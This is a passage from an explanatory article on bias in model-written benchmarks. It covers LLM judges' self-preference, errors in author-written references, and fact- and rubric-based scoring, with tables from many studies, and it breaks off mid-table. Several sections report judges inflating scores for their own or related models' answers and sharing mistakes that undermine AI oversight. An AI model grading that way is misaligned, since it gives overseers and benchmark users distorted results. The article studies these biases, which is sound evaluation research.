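Choosing varied texts reduced the bias from writing the texts in all three models and removed it in Claude. It helped much less when Claude or GPT-4.1 also graded the translations, presumably because varied texts do not stop a judge from preferring its own output.

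There is less support for the idea that a model translates its own odd text better. About 22 percent of Gemini's texts got stuck in a loop. One Aymara text about mobile phones repeated the word "lurawinak" more than 50 times, and Gemini translated the passage as "carrying out various other activities". In Aymara, 90.4 percent of Gemini's translations of looping texts still contained a loop, compared with 94.2 percent for each of the other two models. Given 89 looping texts across both languages, those percentages correspond to 47 and 49 translations out of 52.

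The bias was much weaker in languages that the models write well. When they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara and also graded the results, the bias ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, with no consistent direction. The team also had the models write, answer and grade open-ended chatbot prompts:

| Language of the prompts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −0.018 | −0.205 | 0.005 |
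| Korean | 0.068 | −0.208 | −0.038 |
| Bemba | −0.385 | −0.218 | −0.180 |

Xu and colleagues describe the bias in English and Korean as near zero, which is true of Gemini and Claude but not of GPT-4.1, whose bias was about the same in all three languages. Some of GPT-4.1's measured bias in English probably comes from ties. Gemini and Claude also ranked about 0.11 to 0.12 places better on GPT-4.1's English benchmark than on the other benchmarks.

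The measured bias can also be small because the test was too easy. In Chinese-to-English translation, Gemini gave all three models scores between 5.998 and 6.000 out of 6. Each model still gave itself the highest score, but by at most 0.05 points. The results for English prompts suggest that the effect of the questions in an English benchmark is usually modest, but three models are too few to estimate it reliably.

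### Hard questions and biased questions

A model can write questions that are harder for every model, which lowers its own score without any bias against it. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had models from eight families write computer science questions and compared each family's accuracy on its own questions with its accuracy on the others'. Claude's accuracy was 9.1 points lower on its own questions. The team warns that such gaps can reflect difficulty, and their data allow a rough correction. The middle column below shows how much easier each family's questions were for the whole panel, in percentage points. The last column subtracts this from the family's own gap.

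| Family | Gap on own questions | Same gap for the whole panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Qwen's apparent disadvantage turns into a small advantage, and Gemini's advantage disappears. Every difference except Claude's is well within the margin of error. Claude's result is based on only 243 answers, with a margin of error of about 5 points, but difficulty doesn't fully explain it. The correction is approximate because the panel figures leave out answers that needed a judge. Still, these data show no general tendency for a model to do better on its own family's questions.

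*IndustrialKnowEval* (2026), a benchmark of engineering knowledge, made a cleaner comparison. Qwen-Plus had written all its questions, and Qwen models were among those tested. The team therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 write three new multiple-choice questions from each of 100 original source passages. Twelve models answered both sets. The two Qwen models scored 2.2 points lower on Qwen's questions than on Claude's, while the other ten scored 0.5 points higher. The difference between the two groups is −2.6 points (interval −6.4 to 1.1), so Qwen-Plus's authorship gave the Qwen models at most a small advantage.

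Yuan and colleagues' average bias in language understanding would amount to about 4 points on this test. The way the models wrote the answers may explain the difference. The models that wrote the engineering questions were given the source passage, whereas Yuan and colleagues' models worked from a description of the task and relied on their own knowledge for the labels. An answer taken from a passage is less likely to contain a mistake that the model will repeat from memory.

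The new questions changed the ranking even without detectable bias. DeepSeek-V3.1 fell from joint fifth place to tenth, although neither author was a DeepSeek model and DeepSeek-V3.1's score changed by an amount within the margin of error. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.79. A change in rank after a change of author is therefore weak evidence of bias when the test has only 300 questions.

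The style of a model's questions can also raise other models' scores. *Grounding Synthetic Data Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (2025) found that some models write overly long questions and that smaller models score higher on these than on the original human questions. This effect comes from the questions and is not self-preference, but in a crossed design it can look like bias if the model that wrote the questions is small and its rivals are large.

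The question effect can be large on other tasks. *RankJudge* (2026) tests LLM judges on pairs of conversations, one of which contains a planted flaw. When GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, it ranked second of 21 judges and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked eleventh. When Opus 4.7 wrote them, it rose to third and GPT-5.5 fell to seventh. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979, so the shift was not simply due to the new conversations testing something different. Judges only had to identify the flawed conversation and the flaw, so reference wording played no part.

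GPT-5.5 also checked the conversations in the original version, and the automatic checks removed 379 of 1,200 pairs. If a model tends to keep the pairs in which it can find the flaw, checking gives it an additional advantage when it is evaluated. The same could happen in any benchmark where the model that writes the questions also filters them.

### Ranking retrievers and ranking language models

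A retrieval-augmented system searches a document collection and gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) asked whether a model-written test ranks such systems in the same order as a human-made one. They used four document collections, two public and two belonging to the software company Pega. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions with reference answers for each collection.

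One experiment compared four search settings, such as retrieving one passage or ten, and used GPT-4o mini to write all the answers. The synthetic and human tests mostly ranked the settings in the same order. Average agreement was highest with BLEU, at a Kendall's tau of 0.84, compared with 0.67 for both ROUGE-L and an embedding-based similarity score. Four settings form only six pairs, so a tau of 0.84 means that the two tests ordered an average of about 0.5 pairs differently.

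The other experiment kept the search settings fixed and compared five language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a Llama model. Agreement now varied widely between collections and metrics, and some tau values were negative.

The wording effect could explain part of this difference. Similarity to GPT-4o's phrasing hardly affects the ranking when every system uses the same language model, because it helps them all about equally, but it can help some systems more than others when the models differ. Van Elburg and colleagues suspect that the synthetic test favoured GPT-4o's style, but they did not measure this separately.

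But the references can't be the only cause, because the rankings also disagreed on two metrics that use no reference. One measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, and the other whether the answer addresses the question. The questions alone can therefore change the ranking. GPT-4o mini computed both metrics and was also a candidate, but it computed them for both the synthetic and the human tests.

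The synthetic questions were generally more specific than the human ones, and the systems scored higher on them. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) found a similar gap in reading comprehension, where models, with one exception, did better on model-written questions than on human-written ones. The models' ranking also changed on one of the datasets, CondaQA, which tests whether models understand negation. A model-written test can thus produce a different ranking because it is easier or measures a different skill, even if it doesn't favor the model that wrote it.

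van Elburg and colleagues' two tests differed in their questions, their references and the length of both. Human references averaged 4 words in one collection and 204 in another, while the synthetic ones varied much less. For the two Pega collections, the "human" references were chatbot answers that experts had checked and edited, so they probably kept some of a model's wording too. In terms of the crossed design, the study has only the cells in which the same author supplied both the questions and the references. Had GPT-4o also written references for the human questions, the team could have estimated the effect of its references from the stored answers.

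## Whether an LLM judge removes the bias

An LLM judge can give full marks to a correct paraphrase that scores zero on BLEU, so it removes much of the bias toward answers worded like the references. The bias from the choice of questions remains, because the judge still grades answers to the questions the author model wrote. The judge can also add its own bias, since some models rate their own text, or text by related models, too highly.

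### Who judges, and with what reference

In the earlier question about a price that falls and then rises by 20 percent, the author model repeats its mistake in the reference. An outside judge (any model other than the author) may accept this mistake if the reference is in its prompt, and may mark down a rival that answers correctly. Without the reference, the judge has to do the arithmetic itself, and it will grade both answers accurately if it gets the arithmetic right. If the author model is the judge, it may well make the same mistake again.

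| Judge | Wording effect | Shared-error effect | Bias the judge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside judge with the author's reference | Small, unless the prompt rewards resemblance | Open if the judge follows the reference or makes the same mistake | Towards itself and its relatives |
| Outside judge without a reference | None | Open only if the judge makes the same mistake | Towards itself and its relatives |
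| Author model as judge | Small with a reference, none without | Open | Towards the author |

Bias from the questions remains possible in every row of the table. In Xu and colleagues' translation tests, the bias grew when the model that wrote the questions also graded the answers.

### When the reference is wrong

In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how far 13 judges follow a wrong reference. They took factual questions from four datasets and replaced the right reference with a wrong one. They then gave the judges answers that matched either reference and told them to grade by the one supplied. This table shows how many percentage points of accuracy some of the judges lost on science questions when the reference was wrong.

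| Judge | Random wrong reference | Plausible wrong reference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning first | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The judges' accuracy fell most on answers that matched the wrong reference, because they often rejected those answers. Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, since the judges did not follow their instructions. In a model-written benchmark, the same behavior would be useful because the judge would often reject an answer in which the author model repeats a mistake from its own reference. GPT-5 follows the reference almost every time, so it would usually accept that answer.

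An author model's mistakes are usually plausible, so the right-hand column is more relevant. GPT-4o accepted at least 54 percent of the matching answers in that column, even if all its errors there were rejections of such answers. GPT-5 accepted at least 96 percent.

An LLM judge offers no protection against errors in a reference answer when it makes the same errors itself. Judges applied a wrong reference about as accurately as a correct one when the wrong reference matched their own wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase, so a more capable judge may not solve this problem.

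### How wording can still count

The prompt partly determines how much a judge rewards resemblance to the reference. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, had 11 open models choose the better of two answers. The models' choices matched people's 73.7 percent of the time without a reference, and 77.7 percent when the prompt asked which answer was closer to a reference written by GPT-4o.

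The best prompt, at 79.1 percent, asked which answer followed the instruction better, but it also told the judge to consider how closely each answer matched the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. If GPT-4o were also a candidate, both prompts could bring back part of the wording effect, because GPT-4o's answers probably resemble its references in length and detail. Shi and colleagues measured agreement with people, so their results don't show whether this happens.

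A judge can also be stricter about wording than people are. In *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024), one question asked for Neil Armstrong's exact words on the moon. Human graders accepted "one small step for man", but LLM judges rejected it because the reference had "a man".

Still, LLM judges depend less than similarity metrics on having a reference written in the same style as the answers. *HREF* (2024) compared human-written and model-written references. LLM judges agreed with people more often when given the human-written references. ROUGE and a similarity score based on RoBERTa embeddings did better with the model-written ones, which the paper attributes to model-written texts having similar syntax and style.

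### How strongly judges prefer their own answers

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that LLM judges favoured their own summaries of news articles. But a judge may pick its own summary because that summary is better. Later studies have tried to separate bias from differences in quality.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies, including this one, using an equally bad answer from another model as the control, as described in the first section. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. Most of it came from judges that were uncertain on hard questions and would have chosen another model's bad answer almost as often.

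The preference reversed for news summaries. GPT-4 gave its own inferior summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles an average vote of 49 percent, 18 points lower than it gave other models' inferior summaries. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern. These tests used only 59 to 173 summaries each, and GPT-5 judged which ones were inferior.

Some judges still clearly favoured their own answers after the control. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, Llama-3.3-70B favoured its own wrong answers by 23 points and Qwen2.5-72B by 19. The control may also remove too much. If a judge favours a style it shares with other models, it will favour their bad answers too, and the subtraction will hide a preference that would matter in a benchmark.

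*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a medical study, controls for answer quality by comparing how different judges rank the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to every question, with the names hidden and the order random. The bias is the average rank the other seven judges give an answer minus the rank its own model gives it. If the others place an answer fourth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is two places.

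All eight models favoured themselves, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The two rank columns are based on the study's win rates.

| Model | Average rank from the other judges | Average rank from itself | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
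| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers near the top, while the other judges placed them in the middle of the field. A benchmark with Sol as its only judge would therefore rank that model much higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4 percent of their rivals, but most of that was merit, since the other judges also put it first. Its bias of 0.97 is still close to the maximum, because an answer that the others rank second can rise only one place.

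A judge that gives its own answers low marks may still be biased towards them. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less out of 5 than the other judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher. That can happen if Terra marks every model harshly. It is therefore more useful to compare the marks a judge gives itself with the marks it gives other models.

The judges in this study had no reference answers, and doctors have not finished rating the answers. The other judges' average is therefore the only standard of quality, and a model whose scores differ from that average could sometimes be right.

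*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found more mixed results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 prompts, and the team kept pairs of answers whose average scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each model then compared its own answer with another model's, in both orders. The bias is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the share in which it chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

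LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the largest bias, at +0.307. It chose its own answer in 74.1 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, at −0.229. It chose its own answer in 19.3 percent of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2 percent. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three were close to zero.

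Some of these figures are weak evidence. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, so many pairs that counted as equal may not have been. Several judges also chose differently when the order of the answers changed. A judge that ignored the order would have a baseline of about 50 percent, but DeepSeek-R1's was 10.5 percent. Its bias of −0.097 may reflect its sensitivity to order more than how it judges its own answers.

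Human ratings give a more independent standard. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people and nine models rate 5,364 answers on qualities such as completeness and helpfulness. They fitted a regression that, apart from a term for the quality being rated, has this form:

$$\text{judge's score}=a_j+b_j\cdot\text{human score}+\gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}]+\lambda\,[\text{relative's answer}]$$

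Each square bracket equals 1 if the description inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The constants a and b allow for judges that are more lenient than people or spread their scores differently. The term γ is the judge's bias towards itself, and λ is its bias towards other models in its family. Suppose a is 0, b is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people give two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to an unrelated model's answer and 0.65 to its own.

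GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, two older Claude models were almost neutral, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own. The biases were small, around 0.02 on scores that mostly lay between 0.90 and 1, but a difference that small can reverse the ranking of two strong models. Noise in the human ratings could have inflated the estimates. If a model's answers are better than the ratings show, the regression counts the difference as bias.

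These studies don't support a single figure for judge bias. They used different models, tasks and standards of quality, so we can't tell from them, for example, whether Claude Sonnet 5 favours itself more than Sonnet 4.5 did.

### Why a judge might prefer its own answer

Panickssery and colleagues suggested self-recognition as a cause, because models that were better at identifying their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. Ansari and colleagues' results make it unlikely that judges favour an answer because they have identified it as their own. If they did, putting each model's name on its answers should have increased the bias, but the average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. A judge could still respond to its own style without identifying it.

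Predictability offers a simpler explanation. Wataoka and Takahashi, whose 2024 study found that judges overrate predictable text whoever wrote it, measured predictability by perplexity. For a text of n tokens w, it is

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Bigr),$$

where p is the probability that the judge gives each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if every token has a probability of one tenth, it is 10. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for it. Text by its relatives may too, which would explain why judges also favour that. The small effect of names in the medical study fits this account but doesn't test it.

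A judge may also accept its own wrong answer because it makes the same mistake when it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. In one check, however, Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answers only with other models' answers that contained the same mistake. The results were consistent with their main ones, so some preference seems to remain even when the error is the same.

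A model that writes and judges by the same standards could produce a similar effect without making any mistake. If training has taught it to favour long and cautious answers, it will tend both to write them and to rank them highly. In the medical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. But a preference for length that all the judges share can't explain why a model ranks its own answer higher than the other judges do.

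### Whether a reference restrains the judge

*Reference-Guided Verdict* suggested that judges are less likely to favour their own output when they have a reference. The most direct test of this idea, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), produced less reassuring results. In it, 12 models that accept images wrote one-sentence captions for 4,500 pictures. Every model then scored all the captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

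The team first put the judges' scores on a common scale so that strict and lenient judges counted equally. They then measured bias as the number of standard deviations by which a model's score for its own captions exceeds the average of all 12 judges.

| Judge | Bias without references | Bias with references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.12 | 0.49 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 2.00 | 1.33 |
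| InternVL2.5-8B | 3.03 | 3.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.84 | 2.64 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 1.26 | 2.36 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 0.86 | 2.62 |

All 12 judges favoured themselves in both conditions. Among the 11 for which the paper gives both figures, references lowered the bias of four, raised that of six and left that of InternVL2.5-8B unchanged. InternVL2.5-8B's bias could not have risen much, because the highest possible value with 12 judges is about 3.3.

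The unit in this table is the standard deviation between judges, so an increase doesn't necessarily mean that a judge added more points to its own captions. If references make the judges agree more, the standard deviation shrinks and the same preference in points looks larger. Shi and colleagues found that, for text answers, a reference raised the average agreement between two judges from 76.6 to 81.4 percent. Even so, the table's results don't support the idea that a reference reliably removes a judge's bias.

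Because people wrote these references, the study also can't show whether a reference written by one of the candidates would shift the judge's preference towards that candidate. Shi and colleagues come closest to comparing references from different models. With one prompt, the judges agreed with people 73.3 percent of the time when using their own references and 74.0 percent when using GPT-4o's. The wording of the prompt mattered more. With the same GPT-4o references, agreement reached 79.1 percent under the team's best prompt.

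That comparison measures accuracy, not which candidate gains. To test for the gain, one judge would mark the same answers several times, each time with a different candidate's references. The net-gain formula from the reference-swap test would then work with the judge's marks in place of BLEU scores. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

### When the outside judge is a relative

An outside judge may not be independent if it belongs to the author model's family. In the medical study, judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher on average than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues note that this average includes each model's ranking of its own answer. Combined with the main result, it still allows a rough estimate of how much judges favor their own answer and how much they favor the other answer from their family.

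Let a be the advantage an answer gets from the model that wrote it, and b the advantage it gets from the other model in the same family, both compared with judges from other families. The family figure is the average of the two, so (a + b)/2 = 1.27. The main figure of 1.22 compares the model with seven other judges, one of which is from the same family, so a − b/7 = 1.22. Solving these equations gives a ≈ 1.4 and b ≈ 1.2. On average, the other model in the family favoured an answer almost as much as the model that wrote it did, although the two GPT models may account for much of this.

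Spiliopoulou and colleagues also found family bias among the GPT and Claude judges, but not among Llama and Mistral judges. In *League of LLMs*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2025) used a set-up close to an ordinary model-written benchmark. Eight models took turns writing a question and a reference answer, the others answered the question, and the models graded one another using that reference. No model graded itself, yet OpenAI's models received scores 9 points higher from one another than from models outside their family.

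Models can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour models trained on text written by the judge or a related model. If Kimi K3 was trained on Claude's output, as is suspected, both a Claude judge and reference answers written by Claude could be biased towards it.

Such links are harder to find than the overlap that BLEU rewards, which anyone can measure by counting n-grams in the stored texts. Koyama and colleagues found a strong mutual preference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different developers, but could not identify the cause because the companies don't disclose enough about their training. A team can't predict such a preference from the answers or the developers' names, so it has to measure each judge's bias on the candidates it wants to compare.

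## Whether checking facts removes the bias

Fact-based scoring removes most of the wording effect, because an answer gets credit for a fact however the answer words it. The question effect remains, and the shared-error effect can grow. A language model used as the checker may also favour its own answers.

### From a reference to a list of facts

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the reference answer into separate facts, each small enough for a yes-or-no check.
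2. Decide which facts are essential.
3. Check whether the candidate's answer contains each fact.
4. Compute recall and precision, counting facts instead of words.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{required facts found in the answer}}{\text{all required facts}},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{\text{correct claims in the answer}}{\text{all claims in the answer}}$$

For the earlier booster question, the required facts could be that protection from the first dose declines and that people get a booster for that reason. Model A's correct answer and model B's paraphrase both contain these facts, so both get full recall. A's false answer, that immunity grows, misses the first fact, so its recall is at most one half. BLEU, by contrast, gave both of A's answers 0.77 and B's answer zero. If B had written the reference, the two facts would be the same, so the recall scores would not change.

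Precision depends on what the checker compares the claims with. B's answer adds that another dose restores protection, which A's reference doesn't mention. A checker that accepts only what is in the reference would count this against B, but one with a medical textbook would accept it. FActScore, an influential method from 2023, uses an outside source by measuring the share of facts in a model-written biography that Wikipedia supports.

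### Variants

The recall side of the method comes from TREC, a series of evaluations of search systems run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2003, TREC assessors began to list small facts, called nuggets, that a good answer should contain. They marked each one "vital" or "okay".

Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, had GPT-4o write and check the nuggets for TREC's 2024 contest in retrieval-augmented generation. A nugget can count as present even if the answer shares no words with it. The contest's main score, strict vital recall, is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports.

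Other variants differ in how much they depend on wording:

- **Short exact answers.** A program compares a number or name with the stored one, as it could with FinInteract's dollar figures. Simple rules can reject a right answer in an unexpected format. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) instead trains a small network on a million examples to decide whether an answer matches. It was usually right more than 95 percent of the time on multiple-choice tests, though only 83 percent of the time for one small model's answers to one test.
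- **Keyword rules.** A program looks for required words, as in part of the Khmer benchmark's score. If the author model writes the list and leaves out a rival's synonym, the wording effect returns.
- **Entailment models.** A classifier decides whether the answer implies a fact, contradicts it or does neither. Recall treats a contradiction and an omission alike. *RAGEval* (2025) scores them separately, as "hallucination" and "irrelevance".
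- **Questions about the reference.** Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *CRUD-RAG*, generate questions from the reference and try to answer them from the candidate's text. Recall is the share that the text answers at all, so "immunity grows" would count. Precision catches that error, but it compares the two sets of answers by shared words, which lets some of the wording effect back in.
- **Rubrics.** A judge decides whether an answer meets each item on a list of criteria, which can include tone or caution as well as facts.

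TREC also checks answers without using a reference answer. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors in the 2025 contest compared each sentence of an answer with the document it cited. Full support earned 1 point and partial support half a point. Suppose an answer has three sentences, one with full support, one with partial support and one without a citation. Its precision is 1.5 points over two citations, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5 points over three sentences, or 0.5. The author model's wording and mistakes don't affect this score, but an answer can score well without addressing the question.

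### What the author still controls

The author model still chooses the questions, and it also chooses which facts are checked, because it writes the reference. Suppose A's booster reference adds that protection declines fastest in older people, and this becomes a third required fact. If A usually mentions age, it gets full marks again, while B's equally correct answer gets two thirds for leaving it out. Marking the detail as "okay" instead of "vital" would prevent this, but the author model often assigns those labels too.

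Two authors can choose quite different facts about the same subject. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) matched ten human-written nuggets about the Murchison meteorite with their closest model-written counterparts. Only two of the ten pairs called for the same information, though the others covered similar topics.

Li and colleagues also came closest to measuring what an author gains from choosing the facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote one set of nuggets and a Llama model another, and the team used each set to score 59 systems that write reports from news articles. The ranking with Claude's nuggets agreed fairly well with the ranking from human-written nuggets, at a Kendall's tau of 0.73. With Llama's nuggets, tau was only 0.32, and the ten systems that used Llama scored much too high.

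Those ten systems shared more than a model with the test, because they used Crucible, a program introduced in *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) that writes its own list of nuggets and builds the report around them. A candidate that shares only the model would probably gain less. Li and colleagues expect that Crucible would have gained from Claude's nuggets if it had used Claude, but they didn't test this. The two sets of nuggets did equally well, at a tau of 0.505, against a ranking in which people wrote the nuggets and checked the reports. Claude's set was better only at ordering the top systems.

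Mistakes in the reference are a bigger problem for fact checking than for BERTScore, because each one can become a required fact. A candidate that corrects a one-word mistake loses little under BERTScore. But if the author model's wrong answer to the earlier price question becomes the only required fact, a candidate that answers correctly scores zero, while the author model gets full marks for repeating its mistake.

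A simple formula gives the size of this advantage. Let e be the share of required facts that are wrong, r the probability that the author repeats such a mistake, and q the probability that a rival makes the same one. If the two models are otherwise equally good, the author's lead in recall is

$$e\,(r-q).$$

With 10 percent of the facts wrong, r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, the author model leads by 4 points out of 100. Yuan and colleagues found that wrong labels were the largest source of bias in multiple-choice tests. This finding applies better to fact-based scoring than to BLEU, because fact-based scoring, like a multiple-choice test, marks each item right or wrong.

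An LLM checker won't reliably catch these mistakes, since judges often follow a wrong reference. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) found that flawed rubrics also made judges less accurate. Checking the facts against the source text before the test is safer, and a list of short facts is easier to check than a paragraph.

People can also edit the list of nuggets. In TREC's 2025 contest, four models proposed nuggets, GPT-4.1 merged them and NIST assessors edited the result. Strict vital recall agreed best with fully manual scoring when people edited the nuggets and only the checking was automatic, and least when models did everything, including selecting the relevant documents. Pradeep and colleagues likewise found closer agreement in 2024 when they automated only the checking.

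### When a language model does the checking

A language model can be about as consistent as people at checking facts. In *LongRecall* (2025), the majority verdict of three models agreed with that of human annotators at a kappa of 0.87 on one dataset and 0.85 on another. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) The annotators agreed with one another at 0.83 and 0.85.

Checkers can still be too strict or too lenient. GPT-4o was stricter than NIST's assessors in 2024, but GPT-4.1 was more lenient in 2025. Upadhyay and colleagues report scores from both GPT-4.1 and people for 20 systems in the 2025 contest, based on the same edited nuggets. GPT-4.1 scored all 20 systems higher than people did, with an average of 0.34 compared with 0.25.

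Scoring every system leniently does little harm to a ranking. Three of the 20 systems have GPT-4.1 in their names, and GPT-4.1 raised their scores by 0.09 on average, about the same as for the others. This is only weak evidence that GPT-4.1 didn't favour itself, because some of the other systems may have used GPT-4.1 too.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested for such favouritism directly. Twelve models answered the prompts of three benchmarks and then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time. None of the 12 wrote the criteria, so the study isolates the checker's bias.

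In two of the benchmarks, a program can check whether an answer meets each criterion. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench has programming problems, and the judge had to say whether the code would pass each of 5,685 tests. The team looked only at criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge wrongly marked them as met. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for unrelated models' answers. If a judge passes 15 percent of its own failures and 10 percent of unrelated models' failures, the ratio is 1.5.

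The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 human-written criteria, many of them subjective. Here the standard was the majority vote of five large judges from different families. For HealthBench, the paper also reports how many points out of 100 a judge added to its own score, after subtracting its average leniency towards all 12 models. These are the results for seven of the judges:

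| Judge | IFEval ratio | LiveCodeBench ratio | HealthBench ratio | Points added to its own HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 | 1.54 | 1.16 | +10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 | +4.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 | 1.17 | 0.80 | +2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 | +0.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 | −1.1 |
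| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 | 0.97 | 1.03 | −2.1 |

The last two columns can conflict, as they do for Llama 4 Scout, because the ratio covers only failed criteria, whereas the points also reflect the weight of each criterion and criteria that the judge wrongly failed.

The overestimate of nearly 11 points is an extreme case and came from the smallest Gemma model. Across all 12 judges, the average overestimate was 1.4 points, and five judges underestimated their own scores. Weak judges also distorted other models' scores. Gemma 3 4B scored GPT-5, the best model by majority vote, 12.5 points too low, so a poor checker can distort a ranking more than a biased one.

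On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues call only two statistically significant. On HealthBench, criteria about following instructions produced relatively little self-preference. Criteria about communication or emergency referrals and negative criteria, which describe faults, produced more.

LiveCodeBench shows that an objective criterion doesn't always remove the bias. A judge can see whether a comma is on the page, but it has to work out whether code will pass a test, and it may repeat the mistake it made when it wrote the code. GPT-5's own failures were also harder to spot than weaker models' failures. Among answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio was lower but still between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands, and it was zero in the easiest band. When a program can run the test, a judge isn't needed to decide whether the code passes.

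Checking separate criteria produced much less self-preference than asking a judge to choose between two answers, but about as much as asking it for an overall score. More reasoning by the judge didn't help. A majority vote of five judges cut GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.2 to 4.2, but had no clear effect on IFEval. A vote can't remove mistakes that the judges share, and they agreed more often than chance would predict even on criteria that every answer failed.

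A criterion's wording also affects judges' verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) could predict verdicts on HealthBench from the text of the criteria, without seeing the answers. Some of this predictability must be legitimate, since an easy criterion will usually pass. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which small changes to a rubric's wording changed safety judges' verdicts on the same behaviour.

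### One model as rubric writer, judge and candidate

*BLUEX v2* (Santos, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) uses open-ended questions from the entrance exams of two Brazilian universities. The Brazilian model Sabiá-4 wrote the rubrics, judged the answers and was one of the 21 models tested. To write the rubrics, it split the universities' published expected answers into yes-or-no criteria. A model's score on a question is the share of criteria its answer meets, and the final scale runs from 0 to 10.

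The exam boards wrote the questions and the expected answers, so Sabiá-4 could gain only from how it split the answers and how it judged them. Splitting leaves considerable room for choice. In one example, the expected answer is that the molecule ATP supplies energy to separate the cross-bridges between the muscle proteins actin and myosin. Sabiá-4 split this into three equally weighted criteria: ATP supplies energy, the cross-bridges separate, and the answer names both proteins. An answer that leaves out the separation, which is the point of the question, still gets 6.67 out of 10.

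To validate the judge, two people applied the same criteria to answers by five models, which gave 200 verdicts to compare.

| Pair | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
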